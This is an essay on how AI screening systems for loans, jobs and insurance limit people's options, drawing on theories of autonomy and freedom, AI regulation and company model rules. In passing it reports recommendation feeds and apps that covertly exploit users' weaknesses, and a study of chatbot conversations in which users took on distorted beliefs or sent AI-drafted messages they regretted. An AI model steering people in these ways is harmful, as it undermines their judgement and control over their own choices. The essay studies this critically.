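# Respecting Human Autonomy When AI Shapes People's Options

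## How can AI limit a person's autonomy without changing their beliefs?

Autonomy means governing your own life, using your own judgement and with real choices to make. Most writing on AI and autonomy is about threats to judgement, such as recommendation feeds that exploit weaknesses in people's reasoning, or chatbots that deceive them. But AI also affects the choices people have. Banks, employers, insurers and police forces use screening systems, software that scores people to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or police attention. Such a system can change what a person is able to do without changing their values or reasoning.

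A hypothetical case shows how AI can limit someone's options without manipulating their beliefs. Dana applies for a car loan and five jobs. Software scores all six applications below the cut-off, and she receives six polite, truthful rejection messages. Nobody has threatened her, flattered her or played on her fears. She compared lenders, read the terms, chose jobs that suited her experience, and draws sensible conclusions from the refusals. All she has learned is that six things she wanted are unavailable to her. The case leaves open whether the scores were accurate and whether the five employers bought their software from the same firm, because those facts matter only in some theories of freedom.

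Some real cases resemble Dana's but include other possible wrongs. In Mobley v. Workday, a US lawsuit against a company that sells recruitment software, the first plaintiff alleges more than 100 rejections by employers using Workday's screening tools, according to HR Dive. Workday says the claims are false. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says some of her rejections cited a minimum requirement that she met. If Hughes is right, she was told something false, and she can object to that without arguing that her options were limited. The lawsuit also alleges discrimination. Dana's case involves neither falsehood nor discrimination, so whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

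### How a screening system works

The steps are much the same for loans, jobs and insurance. The builder starts with records of past cases, each marked with its outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid or defaulted. A learning program works out which recorded features went with which outcome. The resulting model, *f*, takes in a new applicant's recorded features, *x*, and returns a number, *f(x)*. The lender or employer compares this number with a threshold, *t*. The application goes forward if *f(x)* is above *t* and stops if it is below. Dana can change *x* a little, by paying off a card or taking a course, but she can't change *f* or *t*.

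*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records for December 2018 to December 2022 from pymetrics, a vendor of hiring software. Employers sent their applicants to the vendor's site to play 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people already doing the job from random profiles in its own database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 produced a "recommend" and scores below it a "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications received a "do not recommend".

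The score measured how closely an applicant's gameplay resembled that of current staff, which may or may not indicate how well the applicant would do the job. The vendor stored each applicant's results and reused them if the same person applied for another pymetrics-screened position within 330 days, so one poor performance could affect later applications.

Nobody opened Dana's file, but it is less certain whether anyone looked at other low scorers. The average position drew 2,404 applications, and Bommasani and colleagues reason that no hiring manager could have read them all, so they treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. That inference seems fair for jobs with so many applicants, but clients used the scores in different ways (some asked for three colour-coded bands, some for five tiers), and earlier research on smaller applicant pools found that recruiters short-listed between 18% and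 31% of people from the bottom half of the ranking. So "the software decided" is accurate for some employers but only loosely true for others.

Before anyone applies, someone has to choose what the score will stand for. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that these systems turn merit into a score, risk into a probability and opportunity into an eligibility threshold, and that each translation is a contestable choice. A lender that trains its model to predict default will approve different people from a lender that trains it to predict profit. On Ji's account, the choice of target helps determine which options exist and who has them, as well as how the system sorts applicants.

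### Four ways to change what is open to someone

An option set is the choices actually open to a person at a given time. Screening can change it in four ways:

- It can remove an option. A letting agent's software scores a would-be tenant too low, and the flat goes to someone else.
- It can raise an option's price. A lender approves the loan, but at 24% interest where a higher-scoring neighbour pays 9%.
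- It can hide an option. An advertising system predicts that a 55-year-old won't click on a vacancy and never displays it to her, so she doesn't apply for a job that was formally open to anyone.
- It can attach a condition, such as being watched. An insurer will cover a young driver only with a device in the car that records speed, braking and the hour of the night.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) argues that a hindrance can either prevent someone from choosing option X or replace X with a different option. Adding a penalty or cost to X turns it into "X-minus", provided that the person minds the cost. The loan at 24% is an X-minus, so the borrower has lost the original option even though they can still borrow. Driving with a recorder on board is also an X-minus.

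An offer, by contrast, adds an option. If the insurer sells ordinary cover at the ordinary price and gives a discount to drivers who accept the monitoring device, drivers keep the option they had and gain another. Monitoring reduces their options if they can no longer decline it and buy the same cover at the same price. Even a "voluntary" discount has this effect when the insurer funds it by raising the price for everyone who declines.

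Hiding an option fits Pettit's scheme less neatly. His remaining kind of hindrance is misrepresentation, where someone misleads a person about whether an option exists or what it is like. Nobody misled the 55-year-old, because the job advert simply went to other people. Her application would have been considered, but she could hardly choose a job she had never heard of, and no refusal letter will alert her to what she missed.

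Dana's six refusals are removals, the simplest kind of limit. One lender's refusal removes the option of borrowing from that lender, but she loses the option of getting a loan at all only if the other lenders would refuse her too.

### What autonomy requires besides a clear head

People often lose options without losing their autonomy, such as when a restaurant runs out of soup. Whether a loss matters depends on what autonomy requires. The best-known account that gives options a central place is Joseph Raz's, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz describes an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, sets out the three conditions that Raz thought such a life needs.

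To be autonomous, a person must have the right mental abilities: enough rationality to choose, the ability to plan, and some self-awareness. They must also have an adequate range of options and be independent, which for Raz means free from coercion and manipulation by others.

Raz used two imaginary people to explain what makes a range of options adequate. The Man in the Pit has food and can decide when to eat and sleep, but all his choices are trivial. A wild animal hunts the Hounded Woman, so all her choices are momentous and she can think only about staying alive. Neither is autonomous, so an adequate range must include large, lasting choices (careers, friends) as well as small ones. It must also have enough variety for a person to use their various capacities over a lifetime, and it must not consist of choices dictated by the need to protect the life they already have. For example, if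 somebody threatens to break a pianist's fingers, the pianist could go on to a satisfactory life without the piano, but their options are still inadequate because all but one would end their life as a pianist.

Dana clearly meets the condition about mental abilities, and apparently nobody has coerced or manipulated her. Whether she also has what Raz calls an adequate range of options, which is much less than every option a person might want, depends on what else is open to her. If forty other employers are hiring and a credit union will lend to her, the six refusals are a temporary setback. If she needs the car to reach any job at all and her rent is due, her choices start to look like a mild version of the Hounded Woman's, because they are determined by what she needs to get by. Neither the lender nor any of the five employers can tell from its own file which situation she is in.

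Some philosophers would reject this line of thought because they see autonomy as a matter of psychology. On their view, a person who reflects well and acts on their own values is autonomous, however few options they have. Steven Wall agrees that the psychology is necessary but denies that it is enough. His *Autonomy and Options* revisits the man in the pit and supposes that he fell in by accident. No other person controls the man and his reasoning is in order, yet he is plainly not leading his life on his own terms, so Wall concludes that he lacks autonomy because he lacks options.

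A defender of the psychological view could reply that the man is merely miserable, and that we are mistaking frustration for a loss of autonomy. Wall's next case addresses this reply because the person in it is content. The only life available to them happens to be the one they want, but they didn't choose it and couldn't have shaped it otherwise. Another person might weigh what they take to be several options, pick the best, and learn afterwards that it was the only one they had. They would think their choice had lacked something. If Wall is right, Dana could lose some control over her life even if she would have turned down all five jobs. I find it hard to see how the purely psychological view could explain that loss. Still, Wall's cases involve people with no alternatives at all, so they settle much less about someone who has lost six options and kept others.

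Raz held that losing morally bad options takes nothing of value from a person's autonomy. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a recent reassessment, argues that this claim is too strong, and Wall argues that for some people an adequate set of options has to include some bad ones. The dispute makes little difference to Dana's case, because a loan she would struggle to repay is unwise, not immoral. Even if Raz is right, the lender couldn't say on that ground that refusing the loan took nothing of value from her autonomy.

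### Coercion, manipulation and neither

Coercion and manipulation both violate a person's independence, but they typically affect different parts of a choice. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what someone does. Coercion affects the person's options. A gunman who demands a wallet, for example, removes the option of keeping both wallet and life. Manipulation leaves the options unchanged but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals", as Raz puts it in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

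What happened to Dana resembles coercion in that it changed her options without affecting her reasoning. But the lender didn't threaten her or try to get her to do anything, and wouldn't care if she borrowed elsewhere. Someone who checks a screening system for coercion and manipulation may well find neither, and conclude too quickly that the system doesn't affect autonomy.

AI guidelines regularly call for respect for autonomy, but the philosopher Carina Prunkl observes in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022) that they use the term differently. In some, autonomy means protection from deception and manipulation, while in others it means keeping decisions in human hands. To address this, Prunkl divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs, values and motives be their own and not the product of manipulation or distortion,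 so manipulative recommendation systems threaten it. Agency requires that the person be able to act on those beliefs, values and motives, which includes having meaningful options. The threats to agency that Prunkl lists include the loss of freedom through mass surveillance and the loss of opportunities, as when racially biased algorithms keep people from getting health care.

The division matters in practice because a test for one half can completely miss the other. Prunkl suggests testing for manipulation by asking people whether they endorse their decisions after reflecting on them. Dana would say yes, because she stands by all six of her applications. To check agency, somebody would first have to decide which opportunities are essential, then find out which ones the system closes off.

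Over time, the two halves of autonomy become harder to separate, because limited options can change what a person wants. Prunkl counts adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want only what they can get, among the threats to authenticity. After enough refusals, Dana might stop wanting the kind of job she now applies for. Her case is artificial mainly because it describes her only before that happens.

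The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, adopts the same division and defines agency as the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices. Its section on autonomy mainly covers declining cognitive skills, over-reliance on automated suggestions, emotional dependence on AI companions and the information people see, with little attention to opportunity. The report's scope may partly explain this, since many screening systems are narrow tools built for one task rather than general-purpose AI.

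### Four standards

Philosophers and lawyers have at least four standards by which to judge what happened to Dana:

- Non-manipulation asks only that AI not steer people's choices by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning.
- Non-interference, which Pettit associates with Isaiah Berlin, counts people as free so far as others do not prevent or coerce them.
- Non-domination, the standard that Pettit defends, requires that nobody be subject to a power of interference that they do not control, whether or not anyone uses it.
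- The capability standard, which comes from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, asks whether people have real opportunities to do and be what they have reason to value, given their means and circumstances.

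## Is it enough that AI does not manipulate people?

The first of the four standards, non-manipulation, fits a common definition of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), an autonomous person lives by reasons and motives that are their own and "not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces". If that is all autonomy is, an AI system that never manipulates people or distorts their reasons and motives seems to leave their autonomy intact.

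### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes two ways to influence someone's decision: changing their options or changing how they understand them. In one example, a sales manager wants her team to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out longer, or she can offer overtime pay. If both fail, she can threaten to fire anyone who goes home, which is coercion because it leaves only one acceptable option. In all three cases, the staff know what she is doing and decide for themselves how to respond.

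*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by thinking about why they acted.

In an example from Susser and colleagues, Uber drivers who tried to log off could get a message that they were, say, $10 away from making $330. The target was arbitrary, and it played on people's well-documented preoccupation with goals. Drivers could still log off, so they lost no options, but Susser and colleagues think practices like this may verge on manipulation. They also think digital technology makes manipulation much easier, because companies can learn each person's weaknesses from their data and then adjust what that person sees.

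Not manipulating people is a stricter standard than it may appear, because manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits the person. Suppose your friends know that you want to drink less and worry about your weight. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober that evening. Susser and colleagues say your friends have manipulated you, even though you made the choice you consider better. By the same reasoning, a company couldn't defend a manipulative app just by showing that its users ended up healthier.

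If manipulation requires an intention, it is hard to see how software could manipulate anyone. Sometimes the intention belongs to the software's designers. But a feed that learns to maximise clicks may exploit a weakness in its users that no designer had in mind. Klenk's definition in *(Online) manipulation* (2021) would cover this case. He argues that manipulation is always careless, though only sometimes hidden, meaning that the influencer doesn't care whether the influence shows people good reasons for what they do.

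### Why even gentle steering has a cost

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch (2023) separates two values that "autonomy" can refer to. Non-alienation means living in line with your own deep commitments, and sovereignty means having the final say over what you do. This distinction helps to explain what people lose when someone steers them towards a choice they approve of.

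Sovereignty, or having the final say over your life, can conflict with living by your own commitments. Enoch imagines being committed to a diet and giving in to a fancy dessert. He has sovereignty, since nobody forced him, but he has acted against his own commitments. If his son takes the dessert away, Enoch's life fits his commitments better, but he has lost the final say.

Enoch next imagines that he keeps kosher but is weak-willed about bacon. The owner of the cafeteria where he eats lunch knows that people tend to choose food at eye level, so the owner puts the bacon lower down. Enoch can still take it without extra difficulty, but he ends up keeping kosher, as he wants to. He has both sovereignty and non-alienation, but not full autonomy, which would require him to keep to his commitments because the choice was his. He kept to them largely because of where the owner put the bacon. Enoch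 compares this to archery, where hitting the bullseye by luck is a lesser achievement than hitting it through skill, even for a good archer.

Enoch thinks manipulation often has the same fault. If so, a strict version of the non-manipulation standard would limit even helpful AI. A budgeting assistant that times its suggestions for when a user is most compliant would violate that standard, even if the user is free to ignore them and later feels grateful.

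### Where the standard is in force

The European Union has written part of this standard into law. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

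The ban is narrower than the philosophers' standard because it requires significant harm, and the friends who posted about calories did none. But it also covers harm to people other than the user. If a chatbot manipulated a man into emptying the savings account he shares with his wife, her loss would count. The harm has to come from a decision that the system distorted, though, and a lender's software that turns Dana down by correctly following its formula has not distorted any decision of hers. The Act deals with credit scoring and recruitment separately, as high-risk uses with their own duties.

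*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to shape the behaviour of its model Claude, says that Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Claude gives special weight to the wishes of its "principals", who are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. The constitution covers other people mainly through Claude's duty to avoid wider harms, and autonomy is one of the values Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm. But if an employer used Claude to rank CVs, Dana would not be a principal. Claude would have reason to treat her fairly and truthfully, but no specific instruction about how many opportunities she should have left.

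OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, similarly rank instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a "chain of command", which OpenAI describes as prioritising user and developer control within set boundaries. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) links the document to the goal of AI that more people can use, understand and help shape, which concerns access to AI, not to loans or jobs. In the Model Spec's broader "red-line principles", added in 2025, OpenAI undertakes not to let anyone use its models for large-scale exclusion or for undermining human autonomy. This protects even people who have never used ChatGPT, and it is the closest that either company's rules come to covering lost options. It is unclear whether ordinary CV screening would count as exclusion. A bank's own credit model falls outside both documents, which cover only the two companies' models.

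Protecting the autonomy of people who use AI may do little for the people it scores. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) distinguishes the autonomy of people who use AI to make decisions from that of people affected by those decisions, and focuses on the first group. It notes that AI systems rarely signal when they are likely to be wrong, so professionals can't tell when to override them. Better warnings might lead a recruiter to keep a few good applicants whom the software had marked down, but a recruiter who used the software with perfect judgement could still reject Dana.

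### What 1.5 million conversations can show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often an AI assistant puts its users' autonomy at risk. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic to their values, or their actions are misaligned with their values. This definition covers more than manipulation. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a break-up message and sends it unread may act against their own values even though nobody tried to steer them.

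The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", on the potential for users to form distorted beliefs, to hand value judgements to the AI, and to hand it value-laden actions. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a user really valued or did next. On a test set, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

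Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had actually happened, and found it for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. The distorted actions included users sending messages that Claude had drafted and then regretting it ("it wasn't me"). These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

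Only a small percentage of conversations have severe potential for distorted beliefs, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. User ratings would be a poor way to find these conversations, because in a separate set that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

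The study provides some evidence about the psychological half of autonomy, at least for one company's users, but it can't measure lost options. This is partly because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they chose to ask how empowered someone was within their situation, whatever it was. On their account, a prisoner who understands the circumstances and acts on their own values can be situationally empowered. So can a person who values close friendships but lives too far from anyone to keep them up.

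A different definition wouldn't have solved the problem, because the transcripts don't contain the evidence. Suppose Dana asks Claude to help with a cover letter for one of her five jobs. Claude is honest, and she sends a letter that says what she means. All three ratings would be "none". But a threshold in the employer's software will stop her application, and the rejection will arrive after the conversation is over. If she had written the letter herself, the sample wouldn't include her.

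One of the authors' examples suggests a wider measure. They say a doctor has the potential to disempower a patient, partly because the doctor controls access to prescription drugs and therefore the patient's treatment options. A lender controls Dana's access to credit in much the same way, but none of the three ratings covers that kind of control.

### Dana passes every test

Nothing in Dana's case violates the non-manipulation standard. The scoring was hidden from her, but it did not influence how she made her decisions. Whether she was owed an explanation is a separate question.

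The 55-year-old who never saw the job advert comes closer to being a victim of manipulation, because the advertising system covertly changed her options. Susser and colleagues are wary of separating manipulating people from manipulating their situations, since manipulators often change someone's situation to affect their decisions. But the advertising system only predicted that she wouldn't click. It exploited no weakness and wasn't meant to get her to do something else, so it doesn't meet their definition either.

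These philosophers don't claim that avoiding manipulation is enough. Susser and colleagues write that autonomy needs a social context that provides "horizons of options". Enoch lists narrowing someone's options, alongside coercion and deception, as a standard way of compromising autonomy. In his example, an employer who wants him to stay in his job makes sure he has nowhere else to go. His decision to stay would then be much less autonomous, even if he knew exactly what the employer had done.

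Manipulation may not always reduce autonomy. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, criticise Susser and colleagues for assuming that it does. They argue that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that whether a given technology reduces autonomy needs empirical testing. By contrast, Raz's man in the pit, who in Wall's version fell in by accident, isn't leading his own life even though nobody has manipulated him.

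A defender of the non-manipulation standard can point out that Enoch's examples differ from Dana's case. The employer wanted to keep him, and the son took away a dessert already in front of him. Dana's lender had no plans for her and took away nothing she already had. It declined to lend her its own money, and it is hard to see how she could have the final say over that.

### Are lost options a matter of justice instead?

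The defender can say that Dana may well have a complaint, but that it is about justice. She can object if the lender discriminated against her, or if society has distributed credit and jobs unfairly. Calling this a complaint about autonomy would be confusing, and a concept that covers every disappointment can't guide software designers. This argument has some merit. Discrimination law is more developed than any law of autonomy, and a company might do better with two clear tests than with one vague one.

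The most familiar tests of justice compare people with one another, so they can miss limits on people's options. An auditor might check whether a model approves men and women at similar rates, or makes mistakes about each equally often. A lender that refused everybody would pass, though it would leave all its applicants with fewer options. A model could also treat every group equally and still turn down the same person each time she applied.

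The defender could appeal to a different principle of justice that entitles everyone to enough good options, regardless of how many other people have. That would cover Dana if she has little left to choose from. But "enough good options" is very close to what Raz called an adequate range, which he thought people needed to be autonomous. The defender would be calling the problem injustice while relying on autonomy to explain why it matters. To avoid that, the defender has to say that the man who fell into the pit by accident has lost only comfort or opportunity, not autonomy. That position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that autonomy means being part author of your own life.

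### Can "manipulation" be stretched to cover options?

Another defence keeps non-manipulation as the standard but defines manipulation more broadly. In their medical ethics book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp count an intentional act as manipulation if it successfully influences someone either by changing their available choices without coercion or by changing how they perceive those choices without persuasion. One of their categories is "manipulation of options". For example, a hospital could steer patients into a drug trial by lengthening the wait for ordinary treatment, even if the patients knew about the wait and could reason perfectly well about it.

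This wider definition includes some real uses of screening. If an insurer raises the price of ordinary cover so that more drivers will accept a recording device, it is manipulating their options. Susser and colleagues' definition would exclude this because everyone can see the price.

Faden and Beauchamp's definition of manipulation doesn't cover what happened to Dana, because it requires an intention to influence and the lender wasn't using the refusal to get her to do anything. Without that requirement, the definition would cover her case, but it would also cover a restaurant that runs out of soup and every shop that raises a price. Faden and Beauchamp also thought that a person could act autonomously despite manipulation if it was easy to resist, so even on their account someone would need to work out which changes to a person's options matter.

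Widening the concept of manipulation also makes it harder to see which remedy is needed. Disclosure often works against hidden influence, because people can allow for a trick once they know about it. A driver who learns that the $330 target is arbitrary can ignore it. But if the lender told Dana her exact score and the threshold, she would still have no car, though she would understand the refusal better.

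### Advice or manipulation?

Both defences assume that manipulation in the ordinary sense is clear enough to forbid. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone has defined it precisely enough to build into a future AI. People's goals are partly unsettled, and other people can change them, even by sharing true information. So an AI that talks to people will affect their goals, and it needs a way to tell good influence, or "counsel", from manipulation.

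Byrnes thinks people usually identify manipulation by asking whose free will was behind an action. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action to Bob. But Byrnes argues that this relies on seeing free will as having no prior causes, when even our deepest desires have causes in our biology and surroundings. The better an AI can predict someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice began with them.

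Byrnes finds problems with several proposed solutions. An AI could try to leave people's goals as they would have been if it had done nothing, but then it would have to avoid telling them important facts. It could steer people only towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection, but Byrnes doesn't know how to train an AI to want that. It could inform people without caring what they end up wanting, but a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands, and what people believe affects what they want. An AI could also learn from human judgements about which conversations are good, though those judgements might shift under its influence. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future AI whose motivations resemble those of the human brain, and deliberately does not judge whether learning from human judgement works for today's language models.

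Suppose that after her six refusals, Dana asks an AI careers adviser what to do next. It tells her, truthfully, that people with her record rarely get the jobs she wants and that a nearby warehouse is hiring. By the end of the conversation she wants the warehouse job. Susser and colleagues' definition helps somewhat, because we can ask whether the adviser hid anything or took advantage of her discouragement. It helps less in deciding which true facts the adviser should have mentioned first, or how hopeful it should have sounded. An investigator could argue for a long time about whether the adviser manipulated her, but could quickly confirm from the firms' records that she had lost six options.

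## Is being turned down by an algorithm an interference with freedom?

The firms' records would show that Dana lost six options, but whether anyone interfered with her depends on what counts as interference. Philosophers who define freedom as non-interference disagree about that. In a second imaginary case, police software forecasts a burglary on Dana's street, a patrol car goes there, and an officer orders her to stop and answer questions. He lets her go after twenty minutes, and she misses her train. Most non-interference theorists would say that the officer interfered with her freedom and that the lender who refused her a car loan did not.

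### Four tests for interference

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1958) holds that people are free to the degree that no other human being interferes with what they do. Being unable to jump ten feet in the air doesn't make someone unfree. Berlin says coercion means that other people deliberately interfere "within the area in which I could otherwise act". The officer did this, since Dana could otherwise have walked to the station. The lender also acted deliberately, but it didn't stop her from doing anything she could have done without its help.

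Berlin leaves room for another answer, though. He considers a man who is too poor to buy bread, although no law forbids him to buy it. Berlin thinks that whether the man lacks freedom or only money depends on a theory about why he is poor. If the man believes that other people's arrangements keep him poor, he can consistently call himself a victim of coercion, even if those people never meant to harm him. Dana could make a similar complaint if she had a theory of credit to support it, such as that scoring keeps people poor by denying them the cars they need to earn a living.

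The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), uses a narrower test: coercing someone means threatening them with harm to make them serve your purposes. A person who has borrowed the library book you wanted may upset your plans, but doesn't coerce you. By this test, the lender didn't coerce Dana either, because it wanted nothing from her. Even if the threat of starvation drives someone to take a distasteful job at a very low wage, Hayek says, the only employer willing to hire them has not coerced them. He compares the effect on their freedom to that of a fire or a flood.

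Liberal Currents' *Liberalism or Inertia?* notes that Hayek also thought a rock climber with only one way to save her life is free, because nobody is forcing her to do anything. By the same test, Raz's man in the pit is free if he fell in by accident. He could still lack autonomy, as Wall said he does. A follower of Hayek could accept that the six refusals left Dana with less control over her life and still deny that anyone had made her less free.

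The officer does coerce Dana on Hayek's test, because he threatens force to make her stand still. Hayek thinks the state must sometimes coerce people, but that coercion does much less damage when it follows general rules that people can plan around. He also thinks that what the law requires of someone should depend only on circumstances they can know or find out. Dana could plan for a checkpoint that stops every driver on a holiday weekend, but not for a forecast that only the police have seen. Hayek's followers therefore have a particular reason to object to stops based on such forecasts.

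Robert Nozick's test, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), depends on rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes the book's opening claim that there are things "no person or group may do" to individuals without violating their rights. Nozick imagines a worker, Z, who must work for some capitalist or starve. He argues that Z's choice to work is still voluntary if everyone who narrowed Z's options had a right to act as they did. The lender had a right to keep its money, so by this test Dana also chooses voluntarily if she takes a warehouse job within walking distance because she has no car. The officer must justify using force against someone who has violated nobody's rights, and a forecast about her street looks like a weak justification.

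Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer treat interference as a matter of fact, regardless of anyone's rights or intentions. Garnett (2022) explains their approach in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*. For Kramer, people are free to do something if and only if nothing prevents them from doing it, and theories of this type usually count only obstacles that other people create. How free someone is overall depends on which actions they can perform together. You may be free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach, but not free to do both if they are far apart. Carter and Kramer similarly argue that a mugger reduces your freedom because you can no longer both keep your wallet and avoid being stabbed.

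Suppose Dana has $6,000 in savings, enough for an old car or for six months' rent. She is free to do either, but without the loan she can't do both, so she loses every combination of actions that requires both, such as keeping her flat while working night shifts across town. The police stop removes every combination that requires her to be somewhere else during those twenty minutes, plus whatever she would have done had she caught the train. If both events count as losses of freedom, the refusal could easily be the greater one.

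On the same approach, whether the 55-year-old who never saw the job advert was less free depends on how easily she could have learned of the job another way. In one of Kramer's examples, Bob kidnaps Kathy and puts her in a shed but forgets to lock the door. Kathy thinks it is locked and never tries the handle. Kramer says she is free to leave, because she would discover her mistake as soon as she tried. But not knowing the code to a combination lock does reduce a prisoner's freedom, and reduces it more the harder the code is to find. If the employer also listed the vacancy on its website, the 55-year-old was in much the same position as Kathy. If the advertising system was the only way to learn of the job, she was more like the prisoner without the code.

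Garnett thinks that prevention can't explain every loss of freedom. In his main example, A puts a chip in B's heart that can kill B at the press of a button, and B obeys A for five years. The chip then fails without anyone noticing, and B obeys for another five. Nothing prevents B from disobeying in the second period, but B is still under A's control. Similarly, if Dana stands still during a police stop because she fears arrest, but the officer would have let her walk away, he hasn't prevented her from leaving. Garnett would say that the officer has still coerced her, and that a theory of freedom must count both prevention and coercion.

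The refusal differs from the stop mainly because the officer took away an option Dana already had, while the lender declined to give her a new one. She would have caught her train if the officer had never been there, but she still wouldn't have the loan if the lender had never existed. For Berlin, Hayek and Nozick, that difference usually settles the matter. It doesn't for Carter and Kramer, because they can still ask who would stop Dana if she tried to drive the car away without paying.

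### The lender's freedom

The best argument for this standard is that lenders and employers have freedom too. Hayek says that in a free society people may decide whom to serve and on what terms, as when a hostess invites only guests who meet her standards of dress and conduct. A lender that requires a minimum score is also setting terms. The five employers can make the same argument, since freedom of contract protects their choice of whom to hire as much as Dana's choice of where to apply.

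Rules on screening also interfere with freedom, because a law that makes lenders drop a variable from their models, explain their refusals or accept applicants below their threshold works by threatening them with penalties. Berlin was willing to give up some freedom to avoid widespread misery, but insisted that a sacrifice is "not an increase in what is being sacrificed". On this view, a regulator that restricts lenders should admit that it is reducing their freedom and explain what people will get in return. That seems good practice even to someone who wants strict regulation.

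Competition is supposed to protect people like Dana. Hayek argues that an employer can't normally coerce anyone, because it can remove only one opportunity among many. He adds that businesses usually serve us for profit and care little about what we do with their services, so we don't need their approval of how we live. Screening by algorithm can strengthen this protection. A bank manager who disapproved of Dana's divorce might have turned her down for it, but a formula that uses only her repayment record doesn't include the divorce.

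The argument works only if a rejected person has somewhere else to go. Hayek says people must have many others who can serve their needs, so that they don't depend on anyone in particular. Five employers that judge Dana independently protect her better than five that buy the same hiring software.

### Is lacking money a lack of freedom?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Freedom and Money* (2001), challenges the idea that a person without money lacks only the means to use their freedom. He sets out the argument that he wants to defeat:

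1. Interference by other people reduces freedom, but a lack of means does not.
2. To lack money is to lack means, not to suffer interference.
3. So poverty does not involve a lack of freedom.

Some people on the right add that government's main task is to protect freedom, and conclude that relieving poverty is not part of that task. Berlin and the philosopher John Rawls rejected this conclusion but accepted the first three steps. Cohen disputes the second step, and for the sake of argument he accepts his opponents' definition of freedom as non-interference.

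Cohen imagines a woman who can't afford to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is able to board the train, but if she tries without a ticket, staff will physically stop her or put her off. If she takes a sweater from Selfridge's, a London department store, without paying, somebody will stop her outside and take it back. Paying would remove the interference, so money gives her freedom as well as the means to use it. He also compares two people who can't board a plane, one because she has no passport and the other because she has no ticket. The state stops the first and the airline stops the second, but both block someone from boarding, so it would be strange to say that only the first was unfree to board.

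Dana is able to drive, and the car is on the dealer's forecourt, but if she drove it away without paying, the dealer would call the police. The loan would have removed that obstacle, so the refusal leaves her facing interference from the dealer and the police, although not from the lender. Cohen points out that Berlin's later description of unfreedom seems to cover such cases. In 1969, Berlin attributed unfreedom to people closing doors or failing to open them as a result, "intended or unintended, of alterable human practices". The lender's threshold is a human practice that it could alter, and by refusing the loan it failed to open a door for Dana.

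The job refusals fit Cohen's argument less well, because Dana couldn't have bought those jobs at any price. Cohen accepts that money isn't always enough, since a seller must also want to sell. But he also argues more broadly that owning something gives you a right to interfere with other people's use of it. If Dana sat down at a desk in one of the five firms, security guards would remove her.

One reply is that every system of property relies on interference. In *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, Freiman imagines a train owned collectively by its workers, who would still throw off a passenger who boarded without permission. A state that gave out sweaters by lottery or queue would still need to stop people from taking one without a winning ticket or jumping the queue. Likewise, any lender with limited funds must turn somebody away, and if it lends to Dana, it may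 have to refuse someone else.

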